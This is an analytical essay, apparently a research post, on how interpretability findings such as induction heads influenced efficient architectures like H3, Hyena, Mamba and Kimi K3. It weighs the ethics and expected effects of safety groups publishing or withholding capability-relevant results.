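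Two experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement. Single-layer models can't form induction heads, and they learned little from context. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it, single-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In the second experiment, the team removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational because the team did not remove heads from them.

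The team wanted to study one sudden change in training closely for safety reasons, because some abilities appear suddenly and a dangerous one might too. But the ability they studied, learning from context, is also among the most useful things a language model does, and anyone designing a new kind of model would want to keep it.

### A test for cheaper designs

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford lab, gives the example that going from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 makes attention four times as expensive, not twice. The lab had been working on state space models, which instead read a text into a memory of fixed size:

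new memory = A × old memory + B × new token

output = C × new memory

A, B and C are matrices that the model learns. Generating each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the model has to fit everything it may need later into the fixed-size memory. By 2022 these models did well on sound and other continuous signals but lagged behind Transformers on language.

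To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) tested tiny two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special symbol appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. The paper concluded that they lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens across the text.

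They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. In the example, one part of the layer records the last few tokens. When the model reads "2", the record shows that "a" came just before, and a multiplication lets "2" into a long-term memory. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication lets the stored "2" out. Other copies of the mechanism handle the other letters.

The team then trained language models with about 125 million parameters and measured their perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

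| Layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity, this layer only | Perplexity, with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | no figure |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 nearly matched the Transformer without attention, and a hybrid that kept attention in two of its twelve layers beat the Transformer. Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which had lower perplexity than existing Transformers of similar size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

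The results also give good reasons not to credit the tests with too much. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tasks but worse on real text. Gated State Spaces failed the tests, yet with two attention layers added it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. If Kaplan's formula for compute applies here, which is uncertain, a Transformer would need about 1.4 times the compute to match the H3 hybrid and 1.3 times to match the Gated State Spaces hybrid. On that estimate, using the layer that passed the tests instead of the one that failed them was equivalent to only about 7 per cent more compute. Although H3 passed the tests, without attention it averaged only 40 per cent on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 54 per cent for the hybrid and 50 to 51 per cent for Transformers of the same size.

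### From Hyena to Mamba

For its next design, a group that included Fu and Dao made the tests harder by using larger vocabularies and much longer texts. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes these tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the study of models' internal workings. It also cites the induction-heads paper as evidence that language models need only a small part of what attention can do, which was a reason to look for a replacement.

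Hyena recalled the right item 97 per cent of the time in texts of 131,000 tokens, while several rival designs stayed below 3 per cent. A Hyena language model with 355 million parameters came close to a Transformer's perplexity with about 20 per cent less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of up to 1.25. The next smaller model saved almost no compute. Hyena's speed advantage over FlashAttention grew with the length of the text, from twice as fast at 8,000 tokens to 100 times as fast at 64,000.

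The tests took a few minutes on ordinary hardware. In a blog post about the work, Poli and colleagues said they found their breakthrough by "scaling down the problem", because designs that did better on the small tasks also tended to do better on real text. A lab short of compute could use such tests to decide which designs to try in a large training run.

Two tasks motivated the design of Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023). One was again the induction task, and the other was selective copying, in which a model has to remember certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Earlier state space models apply the same A, B and C to every token, so they can't store some tokens and ignore others. Mamba computes B, C and a third setting, which controls how quickly stored information fades, from the token it is reading. It can therefore store "Potter" when it follows "Harry" and ignore the words between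 that and the next "Harry".

After training on texts of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task perfectly at a million tokens. None of the other designs, including H3, Hyena and ordinary attention, worked beyond twice the training length. Letting the settings depend on the token also helped with real language, lowering perplexity from 10.6 to 8.7 in models with about 350 million parameters.

Mamba is best known for matching Transformers twice its size, but that comparison was with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained with an older recipe. Gu and Dao report that Mamba, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, matched Transformers of its own size trained with a strong modern recipe. They said that larger models had yet to be tested.

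### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Developers soon combined the new layers with attention, as the H3 team had done. Together AI, a company that worked with Hazy Research, built StripedHyena from parts of Transformers and Hyena. It reported better quality than Transformers at every amount of training compute it tried. In 2025 Nvidia and IBM both released models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

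The largest of these hybrids come from Moonshot, which also adopted Muon. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, October 2025) presents a hybrid and reports that it outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. According to a summary on the site aicatnews, the hybrid generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens and uses 75 per cent less memory to store the text.

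Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses the same new layer, Kimi Delta Attention, for three of every four of its attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* points out that K3, like Kimi Linear, has no explicit encoding of word order. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same base with more post-training. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

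K3 is connected to the induction-heads paper through a long chain of work. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024 as an improvement on Mamba's successor. Gated DeltaNet combines Mamba's way of forgetting with a rule for overwriting old memories that other researchers had applied to language models in 2021, a year before the induction-heads paper. Moonshot's researchers tested Kimi Delta Attention on small artificial tasks, including a harder form of associative recall, so this style of testing is still in use.

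### How the 2023 forecast turned out

In 2023 the online post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 and Hyena as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It predicted that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, and called it unlikely that "this type of architecture ends up being the state of the art".

The prediction about architecture was right about H3 and Hyena, which no leading language model uses. But at least among open models, it looks wrong about the broader type of hybrid that replaces most attention layers. The H3 team's best small model replaced attention in ten of twelve layers, and K3 replaces it in three quarters of its layers. The replacement layers differ in detail, but both kinds store information about the text in a fixed-size memory, and both models rely on their remaining attention layers for the rest.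 Outsiders don't know whether the best closed models do the same. MiniMax went back to full attention in October 2025 after its earlier hybrids had trouble with complex reasoning.

In the same debate, one safety researcher could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability, and challenged others to give an example. Someone suggested Hyena, which had then shown promise only in small models. Commenting on the case study, Chan similarly wrote that others had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none of these had reached a state-of-the-art model as far as Chan knew. Chan added that few advances of any kind survive scaling, though one that did could have a very large effect.

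K3 is now the best candidate for a counterexample, though a weak one. The new layer mainly makes long texts cheaper to process rather than making K3 more accurate, and interpretability contributed to the layer only through several intermediate steps. Still, lower cost counts as a capability gain under the definition used here. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous amounts of text, so a lab that can generate it more cheaply can do more training on the same budget.

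A more direct example comes from outside the safety groups. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that language models direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever these contain, apparently because the attention has to go somewhere. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each attention head a learned way to attend to nothing. OpenAI did not report how much this helped, so the example does not refute the claim about accuracy either, but it does show a leading developer changing a design in line with a finding about models' internal workings.

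Another commenter on the case study thought that Anthropic's interpretability work had helped people design new models because it explored Transformers in general, whereas work aimed narrowly at models' values would mostly help alignment. The induction-heads paper is the general kind, since every developer wants models that learn from context.

### How much the finding contributed

An earlier finding can influence later work to different degrees. Researchers may only cite it, they may use it as a test that helps them choose a design, or it may be a necessary cause, without which nobody would have produced the later work for years. For H3, Hyena and Mamba the evidence shows a useful test:

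| Work | What it took from the induction-heads paper | Degree of influence |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Two tasks that exposed the weakness of earlier designs | Useful test |
| Hyena | Harder versions of such tasks, and a reason to doubt that models need full attention | Useful test |
| Mamba | One of two motivating tasks | Useful test |
| Kimi Linear and K3 | A style of testing, and some design ideas by way of Mamba | Indirect |

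The strongest evidence that Hyena needed the induction-heads paper is a sentence in the Hyena blog post, which says the work "would not have been possible without" research on how Transformers work, including that paper. But the sentence gives equal credit to five earlier designs for long sequences, and it reads more like an acknowledgement than a claim about what would otherwise have happened.

Other evidence suggests that the work would have gone ahead anyway. Hazy Research traces its models back to HiPPO, a method from 2020. Associative recall, the task that most guided Hyena's design, comes from a 2016 paper on a different kind of memory. Mamba's central idea also had precedents. LSTMs already used the current input to determine what to store, and a version of HiPPO had let one setting vary over time. Designers of state space models had avoided this approach mainly because it ran slowly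 on existing chips. Gu and Dao had to invent a faster way to compute it, which the induction task did not help them do.

Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and attributed this to the new layer and several other changes, including better data. If the layer accounts for a quarter of the gain on a log scale, it made training 1.26 times as efficient, which is worth two and a half months of progress at the earlier rate of threefold a year. Suppose also that the induction-heads paper brought the layer forward by three months, and that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years. On these rough assumptions, the expected acceleration is about two days.

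The two-day estimate is more than 40 times the hour a year that the headcount formula gives for a group of twenty, but both the quarter and the three months are guesses. The estimate is also for Moonshot, which is some months behind the leading labs. Powerful AI would arrive two days sooner only if the leading labs gained as much from such layers as Moonshot did and would otherwise have adopted them three months later.

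## What the argument implies for publishing a particular finding

The headcount argument gives an average of about an hour of acceleration a year for a typical safety group of twenty. But a group deciding whether to publish needs to assess one finding, and it usually knows things about that finding that the average leaves out.

### From the average to one result

Suppose a safety group finds a training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5, and methods across the field improve threefold a year. The finding is then worth at most

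log 1.5 ÷ log 3 = 0.37 years

or about 4.4 months of algorithmic progress. If one finding in a thousand is this good and the other 999 save nothing, the average finding is worth about three hours.

The threefold rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year, but one, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models, not training them. For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold, including gains from better data and post-training, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 50-fold.

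| Yearly improvement | Source | Value of a 1.5-fold gain | Average, if one finding in 1,000 is this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 10.4 months | 7.6 hours |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 4.4 months | 3.2 hours |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.7 months | 2.0 hours |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2.1 months | 1.5 hours |

The faster the field moves, the less time a given finding saves, because ordinary progress would make up the difference sooner. At every rate in the table, the average time saved is a matter of hours.

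These figures assume that the leading labs adopt the method at once, that it works as well in their largest models, that it adds fully to the methods they already use, and that nobody else would have found it. All four assumptions make the figures too high. But the average leaves out rarer, larger discoveries. If one finding in ten thousand gave a 352-fold gain, as the Transformer did, it would add 4.7 hours to the average, more than all the 1.5-fold findings together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on such new architectures than on refinements.

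Publishing a method speeds up AI much less if others would have discovered it anyway. Suppose they would have had it in use a year later and, as before, powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years. The expected acceleration from a method that works then falls from 4.4 months to 13 days, and the average over a thousand findings falls to 19 minutes.

Evidence that the method works has the opposite effect. Suppose the group compares its method with a well-tuned older one, in a test that 80 per cent of the methods with a real gain pass, along with 2 per cent of the useless ones. If the method passes, the chance that its gain is real rises from 0.1 per cent to

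0.001 × 0.8 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 3.8 per cent

If it also passes a second test on a much larger model, with the same error rates, the chance rises to 62 per cent.

| What the group knows | Chance that the gain is real | Expected acceleration, no rediscovery | Expected acceleration, rediscovery after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 0.1% | 3.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| It passed one test | 3.8% | 5 days | 12 hours |
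| It passed two tests | 62% | 83 days | 8 days |

Two successful tests raise the estimate about 600-fold. The real increase would usually be smaller, because the same mistake, such as a badly tuned older method, can affect both tests. But a group that still uses the average after running such tests is ignoring its own results.

### Small effects on many people

Even if the estimate of 19 minutes is correct, it does not justify ignoring the effect. Philosophers have studied this inference in cases such as pollution and voting. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, describes a city where many drivers fail to repair the devices that clean their cars' exhaust. The smog makes many people suffer, but no single driver makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit suggests that each driver imagine causing the same total harm to one person instead. Most of us would find it hard to harm someone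 that much, and Parfit argues that what the drivers actually do is just as bad.

The same test works for an hour of acceleration. Suppose that bringing powerful AI forward by an hour raises the chance that it kills everyone by one in a hundred million. Nobody knows the true figure, but with 8 billion people alive, this one would mean 80 expected deaths. A group that would not accept 80 deaths as a side effect of its paper can't dismiss the hour because it is short. It should count small benefits in the same way. If the same paper makes powerful AI safer and so lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, it saves 800 expected lives, and the group should publish it.

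The earlier estimate for all 600 technical safety researchers was about 32 hours of speedup a year, or 13 days over a decade. If every group rounds its own hour down to zero, nobody checks whether the benefits of the research outweigh those 13 days, though they may well do so.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but calls his three main arguments for this "highly questionable". One of them is that a pain can lessen by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. Safety groups don't need to settle that dispute, because everyone would notice the harm they are worried about.

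A group's share of the field's researchers is also a poor measure of its effect. In one of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins them, that person's share of the rescue is 20 lives, but the other four would have saved everyone anyway. If only four people are available, each one's share is 25 lives, but all the miners die if any one of them stays away.

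A finding does not speed up capabilities if somebody else would have published it the same week. But if a new training method depends on four findings, and nobody else would have made any of them, each finding brings forward the whole method. Christiano's earlier objection, that shares of the credit cannot add up to many times the total, is true of credit but not of the difference each contribution makes. If four people are all needed to save a hundred miners, each makes a difference of a hundred lives, and those differences add up to four hundred.

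Some acts may make no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses why this is a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. One common answer relies on thresholds. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25, a shopper who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect is one chicken. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this answer because the shopper may know about buffers in the supply chain and be confident that sales are far from any threshold, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains.

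A frontier lab that already has more promising methods than it can test may do nothing different when another appears. If a safety group knows that the lab would leave its particular method untested, it has a good reason to expect its finding to have no effect, and a better reason than the group's small size. But outsiders can rarely find out whether a lab would test a given method.

### When someone else would publish it anyway

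Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, separates acts with tiny effects from acts that somebody else would otherwise perform. An example of the second kind is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another scientist will take the job and do equivalent work, so George's decision has no effect, even though the weapons may have an enormous one.

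This argument from rediscovery is much better than the argument from small size. Venkatesh lists "my impact upon it is comparatively small" among the mistakes people make about large problems, but accepts that pre-emption can leave an act with no effect. Pre-emption is often only partial, though. A household that emits one tonne less carbon dioxide probably reduces total emissions by less than a tonne, because others burn some of the fuel instead. Similarly, withholding a method usually reduces its effect on capabilities but doesn't eliminate it, because others may rediscover the method.

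Pre-emption can also arise from the groups' own expectations. Suppose three safety groups have each found the same method, and each expects the other two to publish. Each is right that its own silence would change nothing, but if all three stayed silent, they could keep the method from the labs. Parfit thinks each may be acting rightly, given what the others do, even though they could have done better together.

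A group that stays silent about a finding gives up recognition and useful criticism, and it keeps the result from other safety researchers. If the other two groups publish, it has done so for nothing, so it needs some reason to expect that they will hold back too. If silence had no drawbacks, any chance that the others would stay silent would be reason enough for the group to do the same.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that being part of a group that causes harm does not by itself explain why someone should act differently. The explanation also has to show that the person's own choice could help. On this view, a safety group's membership of the field is not enough reason to withhold a paper. Withholding it must also have some chance of delaying the method's use.

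### Publish, restrict or avoid

Hobbhahn and Chan think that whether safety researchers should publish a finding depends mainly on how easily it advances alignment, compared with how much others can use it to advance capabilities. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalls that worries about H3 helped prompt their post.

They think publishing is good by default, because alignment is probably hard and will need many people who can build on each other's work. Publishing also attracts newcomers, gives a group credibility with academics and funders, and makes researchers check their results more carefully. For work that could greatly advance capabilities, they recommend showing it first to a few trusted people and organisations. A group can then widen the audience in steps, from private documents to a specialist forum, a public preprint and finally a conference.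 These steps can't fully control who sees the work, since a forum post can go viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan think the riskiest findings are basic insights into how networks work, because these can change how labs design or train models. Much of training science falls into this category. They see less risk in methods that detect what a network represents, and very little in another example of a known mechanism. They also tell beginners not to worry much, because an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

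One of the researchers consulted would publish almost everything. Another thought the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, since a result too harmful to publish was probably not worth pursuing. That advice is sensible when the danger is predictable, but a group studying how networks learn often can't tell beforehand what it will find.

In the discussion of their post, one participant argued that publishing must help interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. Another guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent. That seems too high for norms that only safety researchers follow. With 600 safety researchers, 5,000 people at the labs and Christiano's exponent of 0.31, a 10 per cent effect would require each safety researcher to contribute three times as much to capabilities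 as a lab researcher who works on them directly.

Soares takes a stricter position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, encouraging researchers to keep their work closed insofar as it could significantly advance the frontier. Soares admits that this slows research, and thought at the time that the field was not yet close to such insights and needed to grow. But Soares expected that if the field succeeded, it would find serious capabilities improvements before it had made AI safe, and would have to go private before then. Soares also considered it much more important to stop open publication of direct capabilities research.

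Soares would like a network of people from different organisations who share findings freely and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. Other safety researchers could then use a finding even if it wasn't published, and each group would have some assurance that the others were also holding back. The difficulty is that members would have to trust one another. A larger network would help more researchers, but more people could leak a finding or take it to a lab.

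A commenter on Soares's post objected that secrecy does more harm than it seems to if you think of interpretability as a set of tools rather than a single great insight. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would prefer a world where, five years later, capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. This is a good argument for publishing software that detects problems, but a weaker one for publishing a training method that makes models stronger without making them easier to understand.

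Christiano's objection is to avoiding whole topics. He guessed that giving up 30 per cent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling down all safety work. Diminishing returns help explain why, as in a model where 100 researchers divide themselves equally among ten equally useful topics and each topic's output is its number of researchers to the power 0.31.

| Change | Calculation | Lost output |
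|---|---|---|
| 30 researchers leave, all ten topics continue | 1 − 0.7^0.31 | 10% |
| All 100 researchers stay but crowd into seven topics | 1 − 0.7^0.69 | 22% |

Avoiding the three topics is about twice as large a loss as losing 30 researchers, at the bottom of Christiano's range. The loss would be greater if those topics were more useful than average, which may well be true of research that reveals a lot about how models work.

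Avoiding them is therefore worthwhile only if their harm exceeds 22 per cent of the field's benefit. Christiano put the harm from all safety research at about 1 per cent of its benefit. In his model, with safety researchers at 10 per cent of the total, the harm passes 22 per cent only if the average safety researcher contributes about 0.7 times as much to capabilities as someone working directly on them. Some critics believe the contribution is that large, but it is seven times Christiano's guess.

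Even if Christiano is right about topics, a group need not publish everything it finds. It can study a risky topic, publish most of the results and withhold one, which gives up far less than abandoning the topic. A group willing to decide result by result can therefore accept both Christiano's argument and Soares's advice.

### Features of a risky result

A finding is most clearly risky to publish when it directly improves efficiency. The general argument assumes that safety researchers contribute little to capabilities because they are not trying to, but their intent no longer matters once they have measured the same performance with less compute. A description of what a network has learned is less risky because somebody still has to think of a use for it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.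 Groups that take this advice will probably produce risky results more often.

The general argument also becomes less reliable when a finding is easy to try. A lab can test a change of a few lines of code on a small model in minutes, whereas a method that needs months of engineering has to compete with the lab's other projects. Others are also more likely to rediscover an easy-to-test idea on their own, so such an idea is most worrying when there is a reason they have missed it.

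One such reason is that few people work on the question. If others would take five years instead of one to find the 1.5-fold method, its expected acceleration rises from 13 days to 67. A group can check by searching the literature and asking trusted colleagues at the labs, but a lack of published work doesn't prove that few people work on the question, since the labs keep many methods secret.

Showing that a method works at scale removes a lab's main reason to ignore a small group's paper. Muon lacked such proof until Moonshot adapted it. An independent group can rarely afford a large test, so it may have a cheap, neglected method with a measured gain and still not know whether the method matters. If the group can borrow the chips, it could run the test first and then decide whether to publish, though this would cause some delay. If it can't, it could first show the method to a few trusted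 researchers, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggest, and ask whether they know of a reason it would fail in a large model.
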